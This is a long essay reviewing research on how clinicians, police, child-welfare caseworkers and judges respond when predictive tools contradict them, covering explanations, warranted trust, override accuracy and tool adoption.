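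Doctors may also believe a model when other evidence contradicts it. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes an experiment from July 2026 in which medical professionals judged how well a treatment worked for a fictitious disease. An AI had wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to the treatment. Even when the results contradicted the AI, the doctors tended to trust it over their own analysis.

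In a bachelor's thesis on 4,905 decisions by dermatologists, Rosenbacke (2026) found that disagreement with an AI prompted them to revise their diagnosis, while agreement discouraged revision. This is weaker evidence that professionals are open to contradiction because, as with the symptom checker, comparing the two revision rates does not show whether the dermatologists gave the AI enough weight.

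Some of the conflict between these findings and the police experiment may arise because the experiment measured a choice between two places, which does not show a partial change of mind. Suppose an officer is 80% sure that the robbers took the motorway and the software puts the chance at 30%. If he gave the software's figure the general practitioners' average weight of 0.54, his estimate would fall to 53%, and he could still drive to the motorway.

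The tasks also differ in how much relevant knowledge professionals can use to dispute the model's answer. Police officers know how robbers behave and can easily explain why a recommendation seems wrong. A pathologist who looks at thousands of cells and estimates that 35% are tumour cells has no comparable reason to insist that the answer isn't 50%, and software is usually better at counting. Similarly, nobody has experience with a fictitious disease. However, people do not always trust a model more when a task is harder. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, clinicians trusted the AI's recommendations less in cases they found harder to diagnose.

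The timing of a model's prediction probably matters too. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. The pathologists had recorded an opinion first, but when they returned to the images two weeks later, the AI's prediction was already on the screen, and they may have forgotten what they had said.

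## Can an explanation rescue a prediction that looks wrong?

Explaining a recommendation made no significant difference to the Dutch police officers' trust, though developers often hope that giving reasons will persuade people who doubt a prediction. Persuasion would be a poor goal anyway, because some predictions that look wrong are wrong. A useful explanation would make the nurse more willing to follow an alert that contradicts their judgment when the alert is correct, and less willing when it isn't.

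### Explanations by feature and by example

Suppose the nurse clicks on the alert about her patient to find out why it went off. A feature-based explanation lists the facts that drove the prediction and gives each a weight. She might see that his blood pressure of 89 raised the predicted risk a lot, his fast breathing raised it a little, and his normal temperature lowered it. Developers often calculate these weights with LIME, a method that makes many small changes to the patient's data, records how the prediction responds, and fits a weighted sum to the results.

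An example-based explanation shows the clinician similar past cases. The screen might display the two earlier patients whose data most resembled the current patient's, with the tool's prediction and the outcome for each. If the tool predicted that both would deteriorate but both went home well, she has a reason to doubt it that doesn't depend on her own opinion of the current patient.

Feature weights describe how the model reached its prediction, and the nurse can judge them only by whether they seem sensible. Past cases with known outcomes give her a small track record for patients like hers, so she can update her view somewhat based on what happened to them.

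### Setting intuition against the explanation

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 26 people think aloud while they used both kinds of explanation. Half judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others guessed from online biographies which of five professions a person had. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then again with a real model's predictions. Eight predictions came with feature weights, and the other eight each came with two similar cases and their true answers. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong in six of the 16.

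Some participants overrode the model because they felt sure of the answer. One ignored its prediction about a truck driver, having heard that hauling private goods pays well. Others did so because part of the explanation clashed with their beliefs, for example about whether age matters more than education. Participants also overrode the model when they saw that it had been wrong about similar people. Those who had no strong view and found nothing to object to usually followed the model.

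Adding up the published counts for both tasks gives these results:

| | Feature weights | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, person wrong at first: person switched to the right answer | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Model wrong, person right at first: person gave up the right answer | 18 of 31 (58%) | 14 of 38 (37%) |
| Both wrong at first: person found the right answer | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

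When the explanation showed feature weights, people deferred to the model almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. They were more selective when it showed similar cases. Their accuracy was about 61% alone, 62.5% with feature weights and 71% with similar cases. Copying the model every time would also have scored 62.5%.

The recordings help explain the 18 correct answers that people gave up while looking at feature weights. In eight cases, they said they had only a weak hunch and deferred to the model. In six, they found the explanation sensible, and in four they disagreed with it but followed the model anyway. One participant complained that the highlighted words in the biographies made them "think less".

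Nearly all the benefit of showing people similar cases came when the model had been wrong about both of them. This happened 23 times, and each time the model was also wrong about the case in question. People got 20 of those 23 right. In the other 55 cases where the model was wrong, they got only 14 right (25%), not much better than the 21% they got right with feature weights. An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin is consistent with this. They showed people only examples that the model had got right, and found no evidence that these examples worked better than feature weights.

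The study was small and exploratory, and most participants knew far more about machine learning than a nurse would. Nobody saw the model's predictions without an explanation, so the results compare the two kinds of explanation but cannot show what either adds to a prediction alone. Participants were also poor judges of what helped them. Of the 11 who preferred feature weights, seven had done better with similar cases.

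### Judging the reason by its plausibility

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that, under a few assumptions, feature weights cannot help someone who knows nothing about the subject. The software calculates the explanation from only the model and the case, and they assume that the prediction is the best the model can make, so the explanation cannot add information about the true answer. They imagine an alien who has to sort articles by topic without understanding human language. The alien can learn that the word "basketball" pushed the model towards "sports", but not whether that was a good reason.

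A user therefore needs her own knowledge to judge whether an explanation of this kind supports or undermines the prediction. Explanations that show similar cases with their true outcomes are an exception, because the outcomes give her information that did not come from the model.

Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 from two facts, age and education. An AI gave its prediction and highlighted the fact that had mattered more. For 106 of them, the researchers replaced the facts' names with "feature A" and "feature B", so that these participants had little basis for judging the AI's reasons. They agreed with the AI in 70.64% of cases, compared with 54.32% for those who could see the names.

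The researchers designed half of the predictions to defy common sense, for example by giving a low income to someone with a master's degree. The 54.32% average agreement therefore combines very high and very low agreement, and does not show that intuition makes people sceptical of AI in general. The table shows this split for the 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The example is a graduate in their mid-twenties, though half of the profiles were of older people with little schooling.

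| AI's prediction for a young graduate | Fact highlighted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High income | Education | 90.7% |
| High income | Age | 83.6% |
| Low income | Age | 25.0% |
| Low income | Education | 22.1% |

The first two rows give different reasons for the same prediction. Agreement fell by seven percentage points when the AI's reason for the graduate's higher earnings appeared to be youth. People judge a reason, like a prediction, by whether it fits their beliefs, and a bad reason can reduce credibility even when they already accept the conclusion.

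The last two rows come closest to showing whether a reason can rescue a prediction that looks wrong. Agreement depended far more on the prediction than on the reason given for it. Being young is a more sensible reason for a low income than having a master's degree, but it raised agreement by only three points, from 31 to 35 acceptances out of 140. The researchers did not test this difference, and it could easily be chance.

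However, no explanation in the experiment could give these participants a fully convincing reason for the low income, because anyone who holds both beliefs must give up one of them to accept that a young graduate earns little. Honest explanations of surprising predictions will often have this problem. If a model disagrees with the nurse because it weighs the same facts differently, its explanation will show her weights she disagrees with. She is more likely to change her mind if the model has used a fact she missed, such as a rise in the patient's breathing rate since she last saw him.

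The arithmetic for a surprising alarm also applies to the reason given for it. After the alarm, the nurse thought there was a 0.48 chance that the tool was reliable and a 0.59 chance that the patient would deteriorate. Suppose a reliable tool gives a plausible reason 90% of the time and a random tool does so 50% of the time. If the reason on the screen is a blood pressure that she knows is normal for him, her trust in the tool should fall to 0.16 and her estimate of the risk to 0.33. If the reason is the confusion that began after lunch, they should rise to 0.63 and 0.70.

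An explanation can rescue a prediction that looks wrong only if reliable tools give plausible reasons more often than useless ones do. If software can produce a convincing reason for any prediction, its reasons give her no evidence that it is reliable, and her trust should stay at 0.48. Training models to give plausible reasons raises the same concern.

People can also be wrong about which reasons are good, and so may dismiss a real clue. One model for detecting fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a warning sign. Chen, Feng and colleagues first use this as an example of a reason that intuition should reject, but later explain why it makes sense. The fake reviews in the data came from online workers writing about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood.

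### When people look for reasons

An explanation can have an effect only if someone reads it. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people from the Vancouver area, none with technical training, about imagined uses of AI, such as estimating their risk of diabetes or the price of their house. When a prediction matched their expectations, participants were less interested in the reasons, and one would "not even waste my time" on them. When it contradicted their expectations, most wanted to know why, and many asked for a list of the key facts. But some who were confident in their own judgment would lose trust in the AI and never look at its explanation.

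The interviews are weak evidence of how often people ignore explanations, because people who think they would ignore one might still read it in practice. But if users seldom read explanations when the model agrees with them, explanations will do little about false confirmation.

Interviewees also liked similar cases for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. One, who felt too young at 33 to get diabetes, found a high-risk prediction more believable after reading about a similar person who had it. A single case is vivid, but it is almost no evidence of how often such people become ill. Others were confused when similar cases had different predictions, although a mixture may be a useful sign that the case is hard to predict.

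Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, found a similar pattern in interviews with 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia. They concluded that senior clinicians would look at explanations mainly when an alert differed from what they expected or offered something new, while junior staff might use them to learn. Twelve of the 14 talked about trusting a tool more when it fitted their own thinking. One senior doctor worried about becoming less certain if a reason seemed out of place.

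Yet the clinicians tolerated some odd explanations. The researchers showed them alerts from a prototype that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead, with explanations calculated by two methods. For one patient, only one method identified the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's own alarm. This did not bother the clinicians much as long as the alert was accurate, and a senior nurse would take the alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great".

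These views are compatible with the income experiment, because the alerts in the exercise were correct. A nurse on a ward has to judge an odd reason before she knows whether the alert is right. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues call for research on predictions that conflict with clinicians' reasoning. People may be forgiving of odd reasons even without knowing the outcome. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which most people who saw a correct answer with a flawed explanation tried to make sense of the explanation instead of immediately doubting the answer.

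### Whether explanations build warranted trust

Supporters of explanations argue that they build warranted trust, meaning trust that is higher when the model deserves it. To test this, researchers have to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this by giving 27 master's students puzzles that involved finding the missing piece of a visual pattern. The students answered first on their own, then after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a written argument or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the model.

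| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which did not make them any more accurate. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 34% both before and after the explanation, so it did not help them spot the AI's mistakes either. With only 27 students, the study could have missed a small benefit, but in a separate experiment with 100 people, adding explanations to the AI's answers on these puzzles also produced no significant gain.

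Larger experiments suggest that explanations often lead people to follow a model more without making them more selective about when they follow it. When Mishra and colleagues added written explanations to the AI's verdicts on used-car prices, participants followed 74.6% of the correct verdicts, compared with 69.9% without explanations. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong ones, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model increased reliance but not average accuracy. People who saw only the predictions already followed the correct ones more often than the wrong ones.

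The extra reliance on the car-price AI still improved participants' decisions, as it had with the partial verdicts, and their accuracy rose by about three percentage points. But an explanation that works this way would also make people follow a bad model. Telling users how accurate the model is would be a safer way to increase their reliance, since the accuracy figure is higher only when the model is better.

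The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on six of the ten questions. Students who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw explanations written by a language model scored 72.5%, well above the AI's own 60%. The students given explanations accepted more of the AI's correct answers (89% versus 62.5%) and found the right answer more often when the AI was wrong (47.5% versus 27.5%). Warranted trust should produce both improvements, but each group had only 20 students, and those given explanations still failed to correct about half of the AI's mistakes.

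Explanations helped with logic questions but not with visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to use on a written problem, because readers have to translate it back into shapes to use it on a visual one. For the logic questions, students could also check each step of the explanation against the text. The two experiments used different AI models, so the quality of the explanations may account for some of the difference.

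Other results also suggest that checking matters. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that referred to specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to cover the same fact-checking experiment as *Show me the evidence*, found that people tended to report relying on the AI more if they made more use of its explanations, and less if they made more use of the underlying evidence. These are only correlations, and people who already distrust an AI may be more likely to consult the evidence.

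If explanations help because people can check them, the wording of the nurse's alert matters. She cannot verify that breathing rate contributed 0.12 to a risk score, but if the alert shows that the patient's breathing has gone from 16 to 24 breaths a minute since noon, she can count the breaths at the bedside.

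## What happens when a tool in daily use contradicts its users?

People who use a tool at work see far more of its predictions than participants in an experiment do. They can discuss it with colleagues, learn what it tends to predict, and sometimes choose whether to look at it. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from American child protection agencies, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

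### Explaining away a score

In Douglas County, Colorado, a tool gives each reported child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. It uses 460 facts, mostly about the family's past contact with child welfare and public benefits, but nothing from the new report. Conflicts with staff were likely from the start. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020), when the developers scored old reports, they found that staff had declined to investigate a large share of the highest-scoring children and had investigated a large share of the lowest-scoring ones.

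*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings that covered 207 reports. The county had randomly given some teams access to the risk score. These teams looked at the score only after they had read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a view. The transcripts therefore record real initial judgments and what people said when the tool contradicted those judgments.

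When the score matched a team's view, the team acknowledged it and moved on to the next report. One caseworker said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good". The researchers never saw anyone question a matching score.

Conflicting scores led to much more discussion, mostly about what was wrong with the tool. Caseworkers made three kinds of argument:

- **The score depends too much on the past.** One team wanted to investigate because a mother had injured her child in a fight. A caseworker remarked that without the family's earlier record the score "would be a 1", since the tool knew nothing about the injury. Another team dismissed a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them.
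- **The score overreacts to certain facts.** Caseworkers thought one score was too high "probably because of the alcohol", when the parents had been sober for two weeks.
- **The score misses the context.** Caseworkers knew which relatives were in a custody dispute and might be exaggerating, and which families already had a social worker. They used the last point to justify four decisions not to investigate.

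Some of these arguments were sound. The county had told caseworkers in training that the tool ignored the current report, so a low score was a poor reason to overlook a new injury. Caseworkers had also just read the family's history, so treating the score, which summarized that history, as new evidence would have counted it twice. The tool might still have weighed the history better than they had.

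But the tool had the same limitations when it agreed with them. A low score for a family with no history is weak evidence about a new allegation, whether the team wants to investigate or close the case. Caseworkers raised this only when they disagreed with the score, which looks like confirmation bias. A more charitable explanation is that a team with about 12 minutes for each report has little reason to examine a score that wouldn't change its decision.

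The caseworkers' claims about particular facts were mostly guesses. The screen did not show what had driven a score, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials. They sometimes guessed the score before looking, and two of them showed expectation-based updating. One guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, and decided to "stick with 8". The other said that if the score wasn't high after a child's death in the family, there was a problem with the tool.

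### Why caseworkers ignored middling scores

Caseworkers had to decide whether to investigate, and scores near the middle seemed to favour neither choice. After a long discussion of a complicated report, one team looked up the score, found an 8, and thought it reflected their own uncertainty. A caseworker on another report called 12 "a very neutral number", and another caseworker described middling scores as "useless".

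This partly misreads the scale, which ranks children in 20 groups from lowest to highest risk. In Douglas County, children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and even those who scored 20 had only a 35% chance. An 8, though near the middle of the ranking, meant that removal was unlikely, not that the risk was evenly balanced. The screen showed these percentages next to the score, but the caseworkers discussed only the score.

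Caseworkers may still have been right to give middling scores little weight. Predicted risk changed only moderately across the middle of the scale, so a 12 indicated almost the same risk as a 10. The percentages would have been more useful if the county had also decided what level of risk justified an investigation. Caseworkers could then have compared the risk for a score of 8 with that threshold, instead of comparing the score with the middle of the scale.

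### How often a score changed the decision

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed a team's decision, both times towards doing more. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but reconsidered some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation.

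We can't calculate a switch rate from this, because the paper doesn't report how many teams saw a conflicting score or how often they brought the score up. The 207 reports include those that went to teams without access.

The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with a ten-point increase in the score changing the odds of an investigation by anything from a fall of about 60% to a rise of about 80%. Even an association would not have shown that the score influenced decisions, since teams that never see it might also investigate high-scoring families more often. Comparing teams with and without access to the score is a better test. In the larger trial that these transcripts came from, teams with access were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

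### Influence without obedience

A score can affect decisions even if people do not follow it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of a similar tool in another Colorado county, with 4,681 children. Access to the score did not change how many families teams investigated, and teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. But the children whose teams had access went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined measure of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

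The teams seem to have made better choices about which families to visit. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score made them pay more attention to things it did not measure, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills infer this from the wording of the notes, so it is less certain than the trial's main results. But if they are right, a switch rate would miss much of the tool's benefit, because it counts only changes towards the tool's answer.

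The difference from Douglas County may be partly due to timing. Teams there had already reached a view when they saw the score, so it amounted to an evaluation of their work. In the other county, someone read out the score after the report and before the team decided, so it could still shape the discussion. Recording a judgment before seeing a score protects people from automation bias, but it may also give them a position to defend. Neither trial randomized the timing, and the counties differed in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

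Supervisors in Northampton County, unlike the caseworkers in Douglas County, acted on the highest scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

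### A warning built from nurses' notes

Hospital staff usually learn within days whether a patient got worse, so they have more opportunity than caseworkers to judge a tool by its results. They may still judge it mainly by whether it agrees with them. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 clinicians who had used a tool called CONCERN for one to six months. The tool marks each patient green, yellow or red by risk of deterioration.

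Clinicians trusted CONCERN more when the colour matched their impression of the patient and less when it didn't. One nurse said a green mark on a patient she was worried about would damage her trust in the tool. A physician assistant said staff noticed the marks but didn't really talk about them, because the marks sometimes didn't match how a patient was doing. Nobody asked for a measure of the tool's accuracy unless the interviewer raised the idea.

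A score that matches a nurse's judgment can also help her persuade others. The nurse who worried about a green mark also imagined pointing to a red one as evidence that a patient needed an intervention. Her example was hypothetical, but it would make the tool useful even when she learned nothing new from it.

CONCERN bases its predictions on nurses' records, including what they write in their notes and how often they measure vital signs. Worried nurses tend to check patients and write about them more, so a red mark partly reflects the nurse's own worry and isn't independent evidence that she is right. The mark can still be valuable to a doctor who hasn't spoken to her. But if she presents it as a second opinion, the doctor may count her worry twice.

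Suppose the doctor puts the patient's risk at 10%, and the nurse's worry is a good reason to triple the odds, which should raise the risk to 25%. If the doctor treats the red mark as separate evidence and triples the odds again, the estimate rises to 50%, even if the mark reflects only the nurse's worry. Some nurses said they had changed or would change their record-keeping to make the score match their impression. That would make the tool seem more accurate to them, but it would provide less information beyond their own judgment.

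Some users still valued the tool when it contradicted them. One nurse wondered why a patient who had kept her busy all day was not marked red, but she still respected the tool's input. A physician saw a yellow mark that turned out to reflect extra paperwork and was glad of the reminder to check. Both treated the score as one piece of information among many, so a wrong score mattered little to them. Interviewees may also have softened their criticism because they knew the interviewer worked with the CONCERN team.

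Clinicians might be less tolerant of a tool that contradicts them when a patient is very ill. In a survey of 57 emergency and intensive-care staff, 75% said they would trust AI for stable patients and 44% said they would for critically ill ones (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*). The questions were about hypothetical patients, though, and did not mention disagreement with the AI.

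### Conflict as a reason to look again

A contradiction can make people examine a prediction they would otherwise have skimmed. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV-care staff in South Carolina a prototype that rated three hypothetical patients' risk of viral failure, when treatment no longer controls the virus.

Many participants first looked for the test results they normally used, then compared the tool's rating with their own sense of the patient. One participant, like the senior intensive-care clinicians interviewed in Australia, expected to open the explanation only if the rating disagreed with their feeling. Another wanted to use the tool alongside their usual methods for a while before relying on it.

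These are intentions about a mock-up, so they are weaker evidence than the Douglas County transcripts. They do suggest that a list of the facts behind each score would have helped the caseworkers there. A doctor who disagrees with the HIV tool can open such a list. The caseworkers had none, so they made up reasons for the scores that surprised them.

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital as they checked the results of AI tools in their work. The tools were used to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. The results often contradicted the radiologists' first judgments without explanation, which left them less certain.

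Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly took the AI's results into account in their final judgments. They worked to relate each result to their own knowledge, a practice that Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogating the AI. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and left the results out of their decisions.

Interrogating the AI's results may have made them usable, or the radiologists may have bothered to do it only because their tool's results were easier to check or more often worth checking. An observational study of three departments doing three different tasks cannot separate these explanations. In either case, the radiologists who used the AI did extra work rather than simply deferring to it, and someone with a few minutes per case may not have time for that work.

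### From single conflicts to adoption

Repeated conflicts could make a tool useless. Users might discount the scores that contradict them, then consult the tool less, and eventually mention it only when it supports a decision they have already made. None of these studies followed the same people through the whole process, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

The Douglas County transcripts show the discounting directly, and the CONCERN interviews support it. But the available records do not show that people then consult the tool less. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, although using it was voluntary. They probably looked at it in more cases than that, since some teams may not have written it down.

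*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a similar tool in a large county in the western United States. After its launch, teams used the score in 4,424 of 12,243 cases, or 36%. The rate was low partly because, for technical reasons, the software could show the score only in morning meetings, which handled 5,864 of the cases. If all the recorded use was in the morning, the rate there was about 75%.

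Recorded use in that county rose over time while the tool's effect on decisions faded. People can evidently keep looking at a score after it has stopped changing what they do. An agency that measures adoption by how often staff open a tool would count the rising use as a success and miss the declining effect on decisions.

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had learned to disregard the score, that they had already learned what they could from it, or that the tool had become less accurate. If staff had learned from the score, the tool's influence might not have faded at all. The researchers measured its effect by comparing morning meetings with afternoon ones, and caseworkers could sign up for either. Anything caseworkers learned from the scores in the morning could also improve their afternoon decisions, which would shrink the measured difference. However, the researchers doubt that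 staff saw enough scores to learn much from them. Their estimates are also uncertain because the county's records did not reliably distinguish morning from afternoon meetings before the launch.

Override rates are harder to measure than use, because these tools give a score without recommending a decision. Published regression results for the western county allow a rough estimate. Teams with access to the score chose to investigate about 35% of the cases rated "very high" risk and 40% of those rated "very low". If "very high" counted as a recommendation to investigate, teams overrode it about 65% of the time.

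That figure overstates the disagreement. High-scoring families may already have an open case, and some allegations do not meet the legal standard for an investigation, whatever the family's history. When teams did look into a high-risk family, they were also more likely to choose a formal investigation over a less intrusive assessment. Determining whether the overrides were mistakes requires following what happened to the children.

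The evidence that people come to use a tool only to support decisions they have already made is mostly indirect. The Douglas County teams welcomed scores that matched their judgment and argued with those that didn't, and a nurse could imagine citing a red mark to a colleague. But these observations come from the first months of use, and two of the Douglas County teams did change their decisions. To show that people had come to use a tool only this way, researchers would need to record users' initial judgments over several years and check whether the share of conflicts in which users changed their decision fell towards zero.

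Staff turnover could push adoption in the opposite direction. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. This does not prove that the newer workers were following the scores, but if they were, an agency that loses many senior staff could rely on its tool more each year without anyone changing their mind about it.

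## How often is the user right to overrule the model?

When the Douglas County caseworkers dismissed a score, they often cited information the tool didn't have, such as a new injury. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described the ideal case. A formula puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, and then someone learns he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs.

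The broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question. Most of the facts people cite against a prediction are weaker evidence. One team cited the parents' two weeks of sobriety against a high score. The sobriety may have lowered the family's risk, but nobody in the meeting knew by how much.

In 1989, Paul Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed research comparing clinicians with statistical formulas. They concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions to it, and so introduce more errors than they correct.

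Suppose a tool predicts whether each of 1,000 patients will deteriorate. It is wrong for 20 of them because it lacks a decisive fact, and right for 90% of the other 980. A nurse recognises all 20 exceptions, but she also mistakes 60 ordinary cases for exceptions and overrules the tool in those too. The tool is wrong in six of those 60, so she is right in 26 of her 80 overrides and wrong in 54. She would have made 28 more correct decisions by never overruling the tool. Her overrides would improve on the tool's predictions only if she mistook fewer than 25 ordinary cases for exceptions.

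### Outcomes nobody sees

Overrides are hard to score when, as with the loan officer's rejected applicants, nobody sees what would have happened under the other decision. A bail judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never learns whether release would have been safe. These invented figures show the problem for a judge with 1,000 cases, where "misconduct" means missing a court date or getting arrested again:

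| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 600 | 90 |
| Release | Detain (override) | 100 | Unknown |
| Detain | Release (override) | 100 | 25 |
| Detain | Detain | 200 | Unknown |

The judge released 700 people, and 115 of them (16.4%) committed misconduct. The algorithm would also have released 700, but with the 100 people in the second row instead of the 100 in the third. Of those in the third row, 25 committed misconduct, so her overrides reduced misconduct only if more than 25 of the people in the second row would have committed it. That number could be anything from 0 to 100, so the algorithm's misconduct rate is between 12.9% and 27.1%.

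Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) faced this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Without assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released, they could only place the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm between 0% and 98%.

The economists narrowed this range by comparing judges. The court assigned cases more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants, but some released many more than others. When a judge released nearly everyone with a low risk score, the economists could see how nearly all such defendants behaved. They used the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released every defendant with a low score.

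They then compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of people as that judge did. Without this step, a judge who only wanted to release more people than the algorithm recommended would seem to disagree with its predictions about who was dangerous.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The algorithm was fairly simple and added up points for things like a defendant's age, criminal record and current charges.

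A court would have struggled to identify the successful judges in advance. They overruled the model about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The successful judges seem to have made better use of information that the risk tool lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a new algorithm to predict the judges' release decisions from the facts that the tool used. The successful judges did better than this imitation of them, which suggests that they were learning something useful from other facts. The unsuccessful judges did worse than their imitation, so whatever else they considered was mostly noise.

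Some of that noise was identifiable. The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is only weakly related to risk. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important to their bail decisions than the successful judges did, and mental health, drug use and the defendant's ability to afford bail as less important.

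This evidence about the judges' reasons is only suggestive. The overall comparison also assumes that judges aim only to prevent misconduct, so a judge who detained or released people for other reasons would look unskilled. But the law in this city requires judges to consider nothing else, and the results were similar when the economists counted only missed court dates or only new crimes.

### Wrong scores on a child abuse hotline

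*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, responded when a tool gave them wrong scores. The staff decide which calls to investigate, and the tool scores each case from 1 to 20. For some time after the tool's launch in 2016, a software fault corrupted some of its inputs, often by recording zeros, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later compared the scores staff saw with recalculated ones.

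The tool labelled the cases with the highest predicted risk of removal from home as mandatory investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close them. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with this label, but only 57% of those that should not have had it. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the underrated families they investigated later received services, compared with 15% of the rest.

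Staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct family history. They were like someone who knows about the broken leg. The bail judges also had some extra information, but their tool was working as designed, so they had no corrupted inputs to notice.

However, the hotline results do not show that staff recognised particular scores as wrong. Someone who ignored the score and judged every case from the records would produce the same pattern. Staff did not ignore it entirely, since they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label after the launch, up from 58% before. They probably combined the score with their own reading of the records, which limited the damage when the score was wrong.

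The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. Some differed from the originals because information about the adults in a case had changed since the call. An investigation could have turned up such information and raised the recalculated score, making it seem that staff had spotted an underestimate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the fault did. They also point out that the staff had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and that newer staff might not do as well.

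### Overruling a correct diagnosis

Researchers can avoid the problem of unseen outcomes by using medical cases with a known diagnosis. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed a trial in which 22 endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They judged each video with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. Tissue samples had already established the diagnoses.

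In 165 of 1,034 decisions, or nearly 16%, the AI was right and the endoscopist still gave the wrong answer. In another 55, the endoscopist was right and the AI was wrong. So when only one of them was right, it was the endoscopist 25% of the time. Based on totals calculated from the published counts, the endoscopists were right in 69% of cases without the AI and 74% with it, while the AI was right in 85%.

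In interviews afterwards, the endoscopists often could not say why they had disregarded the AI, except that its answer "did not feel right". Such a feeling can come from real expertise, but it is a much weaker reason to overrule a model than a specific fact the model lacks, such as a broken leg. Some of the wrong answers may not have been deliberate overrides. In 11 of the 165 cases, the endoscopist had been right without the AI but got the case wrong with it, even though the AI was right.

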